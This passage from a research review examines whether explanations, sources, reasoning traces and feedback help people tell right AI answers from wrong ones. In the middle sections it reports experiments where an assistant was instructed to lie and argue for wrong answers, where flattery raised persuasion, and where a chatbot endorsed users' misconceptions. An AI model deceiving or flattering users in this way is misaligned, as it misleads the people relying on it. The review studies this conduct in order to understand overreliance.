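Other signs help even when the reader doesn't check the answer. A confidence score gives the reader nothing to verify, but it helped in the three tasks that Fok and Weld discount. Kim and colleagues found less overreliance on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and a reader who doesn't know the subject can still notice that two sentences contradict each other. The evidence therefore better supports a weaker claim, that an explanation helps if it contains a sign of correctness the reader can use, and that a step the reader can check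 is an especially good sign.

Whether a reader can check a step depends on what they already know, as Fok and Weld accept. A reader can check a path through a maze knowing only that paths can't cross walls, but needs some physics to check an argument about a collision. Similarly, the two players in Dretske's shell game get different information because one knows more than the other.

Knowledge of the subject also matters after the reader has rejected an answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right. When it is wrong, they sort the image themselves. Avery does this correctly 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Overall, Avery sorts 82% of the images correctly and Blake 55%, although they judge the AI's answers equally well.

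### Exam problems with arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues gave engineering entrance problems to high-school graduates because they wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily check the answer. Each person judged eight answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Besides the four groups described earlier, a fifth group of 25 people read arguments for and against each answer. The prompt used to generate these arguments asked for up to 250 words on each side.

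The paper gives each group's recall, which is the share of right answers that readers accepted, and its precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that readers accepted:

$$\text{wrong answers accepted}=\text{recall}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For reasoning traces, recall was 76.0% and precision 57.9%, so readers accepted about 55% of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives the figures in the other rows. These figures differ slightly from those given earlier, which come from another table in the paper, probably because the two tables count slightly different numbers of participants.

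| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Explanation by a second model | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

As the earlier figures show, traces raised acceptance almost only for right answers. Readers of traces judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time, exactly as often as readers of arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only the arguments improve readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

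Readers who saw arguments on both sides had a higher threshold for accepting answers than readers who saw traces. They accepted about 57% of all answers, compared with about 65% for readers of traces. If believing a wrong answer is as bad as dismissing a right one, neither format is better. If believing a wrong answer is twice as bad, arguments on both sides are better than traces, but readers would do better still by rejecting every answer.

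Any of these differences could be due to chance. Both formats improved on the answer alone by 13 points, but the margin of error is about 19 points even if we treat every judgement as independent.

One of the problems, an integral that the AI evaluated correctly, suggests why arguments on both sides might lower the threshold. The argument against the answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as getting −1 in a step where the correct result is 1, but didn't show that the AI had made any of them. A reader who can do the integral will see that these objections give no reason to doubt the answer. Other readers can take from them only a general reason for caution, which applies equally to right and wrong answers.

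Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the answer, might solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table shows how often each group judged the AI's answer correctly.

| What readers saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Explanation by a second model | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
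| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

When shown only the AI's answer, people who said they knew the solution judged that answer correctly 80% of the time, while everyone else did about as well as chance. Some of this advantage may come from the procedure, since only those who said they knew the solution had to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's.

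In both of the less familiar groups, judgements were better with every kind of text than with the answer alone. If that pattern is real, it fits poorly with Fok and Weld's argument, because the text helped even people who couldn't solve the problem. Perhaps they could check individual steps or noticed hesitation in the traces. Palod and colleagues say that arguments for and against are best for people who aren't confident of solving the problem. This is true of those who might have solved it with more time, but those who couldn't solve it did slightly better with traces than with arguments for and against, and a slightly smaller share of the answers they accepted was wrong (43.9% against 45.9%).

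People who already knew the answer judged less accurately when they saw traces or arguments on both sides than when they saw only the AI's answer. Reading a long text could lead someone to abandon a correct view, but the difference may well be due to chance, because 61.5% probably means 8 correct judgements out of 13.

Palod and colleagues also split the results by whether participants said the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Based on calculations from these figures, readers who said a trace had helped accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. Readers who said it hadn't were far more selective, accepting 53% and 22%. Not being able to follow a trace may be a useful warning sign. But participants were asked about the trace after they had judged the answer, so those who had rejected the answer may have been unwilling to call its reasoning helpful.

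When the text gives arguments on both sides, the same calculation gives 73% and 45% for readers who said yes. They could find the text helpful without accepting the answer, which makes sense because the text also argues against it.

### Claims that readers had or hadn't met before

In other experiments, readers can check the AI's answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a scone can contain a third of a day's recommended calories. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim, then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

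Written explanations made no clear difference. People who saw only the verdict, a certainty score and the evidence passages used 72.8% of the right verdicts and 35.5% of the wrong ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since the passages let readers check a verdict and the explanations mostly described the passages. But every participant could open the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have judged without it.

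Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes this experiment. Across the three groups, people used the AI's verdict 53% of the time for claims they already knew something about and 56% of the time for claims that were new to them.

This result doesn't show that knowledge made no difference. Half the verdicts were wrong, so a reader who used every right verdict and no wrong ones would score 50%, the same as a reader who tossed a coin. Sun doesn't report results for right and wrong verdicts separately for known and unknown claims. The design also left little room for knowledge to matter. The researchers had replaced claims that seemed too familiar in a pilot study, and they told participants to disregard what they already knew. Participants reported full knowledge of a claim only 2.5% of the time.

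In everyday use, most people probably resemble the readers who can't solve the problem. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, used GPT-4-Turbo to rate the expertise of the user and the chatbot in 25,033 Microsoft Bing Copilot conversations from June 2024. It rated the user below the chatbot in 80.1% of conversations, and classed 63.9% of users as novices and 1.6% as experts. In 57.4% of conversations, the chatbot's replies seemed to suit someone more knowledgeable than the user.

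These ratings measure how expert the messages sounded. A doctor who types a short question can look like a novice, and a fluent reply can look expert and be wrong. Palta and colleagues also estimated users' satisfaction, again with a language model, and found that it was generally higher when the chatbot sounded expert, even for beginners. These estimates don't measure whether users could tell good replies from bad ones, and people who can't follow a reply may still be pleased with it.

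### Experts who reject good advice

Experts should be better at finding errors, but they may also reject advice that is better than their own judgement. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults whether examples of praise for a student were effective. Praise counted as effective if it recognised the student's effort rather than just saying "good job". The participants received advice from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time.

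The paper's overall averages include a round without AI. Leaving that round out gives these results:

| | Tutors | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 82% | 89% |
| Followed wrong advice | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |

The tutors followed less of the AI's advice than the other adults did, whether it was right or wrong, and were hardly better at telling the two apart. They differed mainly in needing to be more convinced before accepting advice, which is a disadvantage when the advice is usually right. At these rates of acceptance, the tutors would have been more accurate than the other adults only if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time. Both groups would have done better if they had always followed the AI's advice.

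Without AI, the tutors did no better than the others, so they weren't really experts at this task. Everyone had just completed a short training module on praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The experiment therefore mainly shows what happens when people have reason to consider themselves experts but aren't more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a similar result from a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, where those who overestimated their competence tended to rely too little on AI.

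In Chen and colleagues' experiment, written reasons made people in both groups follow more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't significantly change their accuracy.

Doctors with real expertise can make the same mistake. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Those who dismissed the advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. Novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. This could again reflect different thresholds for accepting advice. The summary gives no rates that would show whether the experienced radiologists were also better at telling good advice from bad.

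A reader may also have false beliefs about a subject. This may be worse than having no beliefs about it, because the reader won't suspect false statements that match their own beliefs. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which novices worked on complex problems with a chatbot that either endorsed or corrected their misconceptions. Unhelpful overreliance occurred in 47.4% of interactions with the endorsing chatbot and 3% of those with the correcting one. Yet 71% of participants didn't notice the flattery, and they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable.

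### What learning about AI changes

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), high-school seniors solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Some of them first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text didn't reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, students who had read the text ignored more of the correct suggestions. If general knowledge of AI mainly affects the threshold for accepting an answer, the text should have made them more cautious about the wrong suggestions too.

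Direct warnings had a similar result in an experiment by Peters and Scharlau, described in *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* by the German research centre TRR 318. Participants classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that grew less reliable. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse. In *Show Me How* (2025), users who knew about the problems of language models treated a chatbot's replies more cautiously than novices did, but the study didn't measure whether they accepted fewer wrong replies.

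Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop, where they learned why fluent replies can be wrong, then practised judging replies and improving their questions. Two days after the workshop, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

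Pupils from the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete questions unchanged, while the other pupils used 66.7%. Both groups used the complete questions about equally often. After using an incomplete question, workshop pupils asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, and the others did so 27.9% of the time. Workshop pupils also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's replies were correct. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the other pupils.

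These pupils learned something more specific than caution. A reply to an incomplete question is often vague or incomplete, and pupils can notice this by comparing it with the task, even if they don't know the science. But a wrong suggestion for a puzzle may look exactly like a right one. These differences could explain why the workshop helped and Puppart and Aru's text didn't, though the workshop was also longer and included practice.

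The evidence for the workshop has weaknesses too. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, and the analysis left out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The workshop group did better on a direct measure of how well pupils told complete questions from incomplete ones, but the difference was not significant.

Recognising AI-written text is a different skill from judging its reliability. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters compared advice on well-being from language models with advice from Reddit users. They often recognised the models' advice and still preferred it, and their previous use of language models made little difference to their ratings. The models' advice may have been better, so preferring it wasn't necessarily an error.

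People who know more about AI may also be too sure of themselves. Koch describes the first of two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people who solved LSAT-style problems with a language model scored about 3 points higher than a comparison group but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, which seems to describe the same research, reports that people with greater AI literacy overestimated themselves more than others did. This finding is about how people judge their own performance, not how they judge particular answers. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes about AI were almost uncorrelated with their scores (0.01), so asking people how well they understand AI may reveal little about how well they use it.

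## Whether readers learn a system's reliability by using it

People who know neither the subject nor how language models work could still learn how far to trust a chatbot by seeing how its earlier answers turned out. Shaw and Nave tested feedback only together with a bonus. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback on its own in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

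### Five conversations with an assistant

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In one, they had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool (it falls). In the first two experiments, people got 49% right, no better than chance. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0%, which the researchers treated as a pure guess, to 100%.

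Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The assistant had hidden instructions that specified which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, so the share of people who switched measures how much they relied on it.

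Participants saw the right answer after every conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. In both, the fifth question was one the participant was very unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned participants to get this feedback or not. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant had to talk them out of a right answer. Some participants got only a fixed hint, a single message giving an answer without reasons. These three experiments used GPT-4.5. The fourth gave everyone feedback and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants with the same instructions.

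The last three columns show how many people switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question, grouped by how often the adviser had been right before.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Initial confidence | Always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, AI | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, AI | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, AI | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
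| Third, AI | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| Third, fixed hint | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| Third, fixed hint | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| Fourth, AI | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| Fourth, human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

The assistant's record made a large difference when participants received feedback, but no detectable difference when they didn't, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In that last group, almost half the participants gave up a right answer they had been very sure of, on the advice of an assistant that had been wrong all four times.

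Everyone in the 67% also gave up a right answer, so that figure isn't a success either. They had correctly learned that the assistant was reliable, which made them easier to mislead on the one question where it wasn't.

A good record also made fixed hints more persuasive, so people can learn from feedback without a conversation. Conversation mainly made the assistant more persuasive overall. In the third experiment, 42% of people switched after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint.

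Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant, participants' final answers matched GPT-5's 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65%. The human advisers weren't experts, and their messages were about a quarter as long. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People might rely much more on a doctor or a teacher.

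### What a rational learner would do

Suppose someone expects an assistant to be right 90% of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if they had already seen nine right answers and one wrong one. After *r* more right answers and *w* more wrong ones, they should expect an accuracy of

$$\frac{9+r}{10+r+w}$$

If a user initially estimates a system's reliability at 90% and gives that estimate the weight of ten observations, four failures in a row lower it to 9/14, or 64%. Nine in a row would be needed to bring it below 50%. If the initial estimate had the weight of only two observations, four failures would lower it to 30%, and if it had the weight of a hundred, to 87%. So people who see the same four failures can reasonably reach very different conclusions.

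This makes the 61% in the first experiment seem more reasonable. A confidence of 21% on the researchers' scale means that participants thought their own answer was about 60% likely to be right. If an assistant with an expected accuracy of 64% disagrees, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, they should lower that estimate to 46%, so switching is slightly better.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways learning can fail. Feedback may leave people's stated beliefs unchanged, change them too little, or change them without changing what people do. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, most participants took the always-wrong assistant's advice on the fifth question, and afterwards rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. If they already thought this poorly of it when they took the advice, their beliefs had changed without changing their behaviour. But people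 who think an adviser is poor may still trust it slightly more than their own guess.

A learner who had considered that the assistant might usually be wrong should react much more strongly. Suppose they start with a 95% chance that the assistant is right nine times out of ten and a 5% chance that it is wrong nine times out of ten. Four wrong answers in a row are about 6,600 times as likely from the bad assistant as from the good one. The learner should then be 99.7% sure that they have the bad one and expect its next answer to be right only about 10% of the time. Since there are only two options, they should pick the one it argues against. Participants had some reason to think this way, since they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations for the always-wrong assistant's false statements (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

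Feedback also showed participants how reliable their own confidence was. In the third experiment, the researchers had chosen the first four questions so that participants were confident about all of them and wrong about two. Participants who reported 95% confidence thought their answer 97.5% likely to be right. After the assistant has answered four questions correctly, the learner with the formula expects it to be 93% accurate. If it then disagrees with an answer they gave with 95% confidence, they should still think their own answer 75% likely to be right and keep it. Someone who concluded from the feedback that their confidence meant nothing should think their own answer only 7% likely to be right. They would have been right to doubt themselves, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

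### Learning without feedback

Without feedback, users can judge an assistant only against their own knowledge. In these experiments, the assistant agreed with each participant on two of the first four questions, whether it was always right or never right. Participants therefore couldn't learn anything about its accuracy from how often it agreed with them.

Participants got some information from the assistant's arguments. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, they accepted the assistant's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, counting only the first four questions and cases where it disagreed with them. Yet this didn't make them more sceptical of the always-wrong assistant on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant was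 unreliable.

A simpler explanation may be that people count an answer as right whenever they end up accepting it. The always-wrong assistant agreed with them in two of the four conversations, on questions they had got wrong, and persuaded them in about one of the other two. If so, they would think it was right about three times out of four, compared with 3.6 times for the always-right assistant. Someone who initially expected 90% accuracy would now expect 85% from the first and 90% from the second, which is hardly enough to change what they do next.

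Jones and colleagues deliberately balanced agreement and disagreement, which removed a clue that people may have in ordinary use. They cite experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger and by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people learned how good an adviser was without feedback. If someone gets 70% of two-choice questions right alone, and their mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, they will agree with a 90% accurate assistant 66% of the time and with a 60% accurate one 54% of the time. They could use that difference to tell the assistants apart, but they would need roughly nine times as many questions as with an answer key. If they share the assistant's misconceptions, agreement will make it seem better than it is.

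Real feedback is often selective too. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* analyses a decision maker, such as a doctor considering biopsies, who finds out whether a machine was right only if they act. A doctor who overrules the machine and doesn't order a biopsy gets no result to learn from. In this model, the doctor may never settle whether the machine is better, or may wrongly come to believe that it is. Chatbot users who look up only the answers they doubt have a similar problem, because they miss the mistakes in the answers they trust.

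### When true claims were more convincing

If true claims are easier to argue for, people should have some protection even against an assistant whose record they don't know. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments, using only those where an AI assistant disagreed with the participant and its record couldn't explain the result. The assistant persuaded participants 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

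Almost all of this advantage came from people who were already confident. True answers had an advantage of about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%. Confidence made people who were right much harder to persuade, but made less difference to people who were wrong. With fixed hints, true answers had no advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from the discussion. People who ask a chatbot about something they don't know will seldom be as confident as this protection seems to require.

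Some of the advantage may also come from conversations in which the assistant abandoned a false position. GPT-4.5 sometimes did this, most often when it had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles every day would reach half its day-10 size on day 5. (The answer is day 9.) Without those conversations, the overall advantage is slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant, though the effect of confidence remains. GPT-5 never abandoned its position in 702 conversations. In the fourth experiment, it persuaded people of true answers 78% of the time and false ones 63%, a difference that could be chance. Human advisers persuaded people of true answers 65% of the time and false ones 33%, a clearer difference.

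Of the tactics the researchers looked for, flattery was most closely associated with persuading participants. When the assistant's first message flattered the participant, the odds that they ended up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may have been more common with people who were already easy to persuade. Flattery also can't be the main reason the assistants were persuasive, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive while flattering people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

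People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, were somewhat harder to persuade. The assistant persuaded people who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait 3.9 percentage points less often. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were no more resistant than others.

### From one kind of question to another

A chatbot's record on recipes may be a poor guide to its reliability on tax law. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, and could revise their estimate after seeing its answer to a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

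For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. A small language model trained on the judgements predicted fairly well when they would (an AUC of 0.81). It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, if an AI system fails a basic question about colour, people are likely to change their minds about whether it can answer a complex chemistry question, but they learn little if it gets the colour right.

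Vafa and colleagues also concluded that larger models can do worse when mistakes are very harmful, because people become too confident in them. The evidence is weak. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the model, on average, on the questions it gets wrong. The number of such questions barely affects it. People may have doubted GPT-4 slightly less on the questions it got wrong, but a model that makes fewer mistakes could still cause less harm overall.

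Generalising from easy questions to hard ones makes sense with people, since someone who fails at simple sums will probably fail at algebra. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect the same of AI. They used school mathematics problems on which GPT-3.5's success was unrelated to the share of people who answered correctly. For each percentage-point drop in that share, participants' estimate of the chance of success fell by 0.65 points for a human and 0.32 points for the AI. Participants therefore expected human difficulty to matter less for the AI than for a human, but still far more than it did. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a related tendency for people to project themselves onto an AI ("self-projection").

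Experience didn't fully correct this. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and after each one they saw whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easier and harder problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on the easier ones and 23% on the harder ones. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds of problem when it had a name and a human-like style, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box".

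The presentation had a striking effect, but some of these people had seen too few answers to tell whether the human or the AI was better. There were 30 easier problems. If someone tried the human and the AI on 15 each, the AI would do at least as well about 30% of the time by luck alone. The mistake was also fairly minor, and lost them about one right answer in every eight or nine easier problems.

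Strange mistakes seem to damage trust more than ordinary ones. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. The answers were equally useless, but some were less like mistakes a person would make. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, and advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on which baby food is best. After seeing the stranger mistakes, 39% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the more understandable ones. The chatbot was usually right, so a few odd replies were a poor reason to avoid it.

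Current models fail far fewer simple tasks than GPT-3.5 did, but their reliability can still vary between similar questions. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with weaker stretches between them. If half the gaps are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But long gaps make up 80% of the distance, so at a typical point in the crossing, a walker is over a gap that averages 6.8 metres. A benchmark that counted every gap equally would therefore overstate the model's reliability, though one that sampled questions the way users ask them would not. In this analysis, users have to learn where the gaps are as well as their average length, and Gans shows that this can be slow even for a sophisticated learner.

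### Months of ordinary use

The five conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment together lasted about six minutes. Participants weren't rewarded for being right, and the assistant was trying to persuade them. A regular user has hundreds of conversations, chooses the questions and can look up the answers. Even if they don't, some answers get tested in use, for instance when a recipe fails or a program crashes, but others may never be.

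In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded participants in 83% of first conversations in which they disagreed with it, before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. But many participants may have gained that trust before the experiment, by using chatbots that were usually right.

Data from real use don't yet show whether people get better at spotting wrong answers. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for its chatbot Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The long-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 points among people doing the same task. They may have learned to ask better questions or to use Claude for things it does well. But Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and one that ended with a convincing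 wrong answer could count as a success. Anthropic acknowledges that people who found Claude unhelpful may also have stopped using it, which would leave the more successful users in the long-standing group.

Experienced users seem to supervise AI less. The technology news site The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that people give it more autonomy as they gain experience. This could be a reasonable response to a good record, particularly as programmers can often see whether code works, or it could reflect improvements in the tool. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people in three waves, raises the possibility that they came to rely too much on AI for complex technical tasks, trusting it beyond what they could verify.

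Some of this learning will get harder as models improve, because users learn much of it from mistakes and better models make fewer. To tell whether a chatbot is right 95% or 98% of the time, someone would need to check around 200 of its answers. If its accuracy differs between medicine, law and cooking, they would need to check about that many in each subject, and a new version of the model could make their results out of date before they finished.

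## Which changes to an answer help readers tell right from wrong

Most chatbot users will never check enough answers to learn how reliable a system is on each subject. Developers can try to help by changing the display, for example by adding sources or asking users for their own answer first. Ideally, users would then accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Many changes instead lead users to accept more of both or fewer of both, and whether that helps depends on how often the system is right and how much harm a mistake does.

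Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, and suppose that believing a wrong answer is *c* times as bad as dismissing a right one. If a change adds Δ*R* to the acceptance rate for right answers and Δ*W* to the rate for wrong ones, readers are better off with it when

$$p\,\Delta R > c\,(1-p)\,\Delta W$$

A change always helps readers tell right from wrong if it raises acceptance of right answers and lowers acceptance of wrong ones. If both rates rise or fall by the same amount, readers have only become more or less willing to accept answers in general.

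### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources on 308 US adults, who answered eight questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system. Each question had two possible answers. One question asked whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so half the answers were wrong. The researchers didn't tell participants how many answers were wrong or give them feedback.

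| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

With no supporting text, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen hard questions. They tried 32 on a separate group of 50 people and kept only those that fewer than half got right. Each question had two options, so most people favoured the wrong one. For example, one question asked whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young (they don't, since echidnas also lay eggs). When Theta was wrong, its answer usually matched what people already thought.

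Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so they helped whatever the stakes. They also added facts that were not in the question or the answer, and even Guo and colleagues' ideal reader can gain from such facts. The researchers had ChatGPT argue for both right and wrong answers, but the links led to real pages, which tended to be accurate whichever answer they accompanied.

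Explanations alone raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues emphasise the danger of the second increase. The difference between the increases could easily be due to chance, and acceptance of wrong answers had less room to grow. But by the formula above, the explanations did more good than harm unless believing a wrong answer was at least 2.4 times as bad as dismissing a right one. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and readers had accepted its answers at the same rates, that threshold would have been over 20 times as bad.

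If believing a wrong answer is as bad as failing to believe a right one, adding an explanation to an answer that already has sources improves readers' accuracy as long as the AI is right more than 57% of the time. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the explanation is worth adding unless believing a wrong answer is nearly seven times as bad. So the common format of an explanation with links may suit everyday questions, while links alone may be safer when a wrong answer could do serious harm. These calculations assume that people would treat a more accurate system the way they treated Theta, which they might not.

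Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since only three had contradictory explanations and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random.

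In this experiment, an explanation contained a contradiction only when the answer was wrong, yet readers still accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. That seems sensible, but it wouldn't help with wrong answers that had consistent explanations, which were three times as common here.

Explanations also reduced how often participants had a follow-up question, from about two thirds of Theta's answers with no supporting text to 28% with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources alone were more useful, because participants had a follow-up question for 47% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones.

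### Whether readers open the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. The table splits the acceptance rates by whether participants opened a source.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources available | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 points |
| Sources available, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 points |
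| Opened at least one | 81.7% | 63.0% | 18.7 points |

People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so the last row probably overstates the benefit of opening them. Even after opening a source, participants accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

When participants opened a source, they spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question and got 60.1% right. When they didn't, they spent 1.1 minutes and got 49.2% right. If opening sources caused this whole difference, each additional right answer took nine or ten extra minutes. That is a long time to spend on a question about echidnas, so ignoring the links wasn't necessarily careless, but it would be worthwhile for someone deciding whether two medicines are safe together.

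People open sources much more often in some settings than in others. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. They checked sources in 64% of cases, compared with 26% in the online experiment. One of them was working out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square, and found by checking sources that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size.

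The same 16 people then repeated their tasks using suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

In *Show me the evidence*, the AI's verdict and two passages of evidence were on the same screen. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three opened none. The placement and the task, which was to decide whether the verdict was good enough to use, probably both encouraged checking. Written explanations reduced it. Among participants who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened both passages for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw an explanation. The three groups still judged the verdicts about equally well.

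Outside experiments, people can also search the web. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult questions, each with four options and a chatbot's answer. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether participants checked its answer, which depended instead on their individual habits.

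Visiting more ordinary websites wasn't associated with higher accuracy either, perhaps because of how the researchers chose the chatbot's wrong answers. For each one, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results, so people who searched would often have found pages that seemed to confirm the mistake. Consulting a second AI tool was associated with higher accuracy, though people chose for themselves whether to do so.

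### Comments on exam questions

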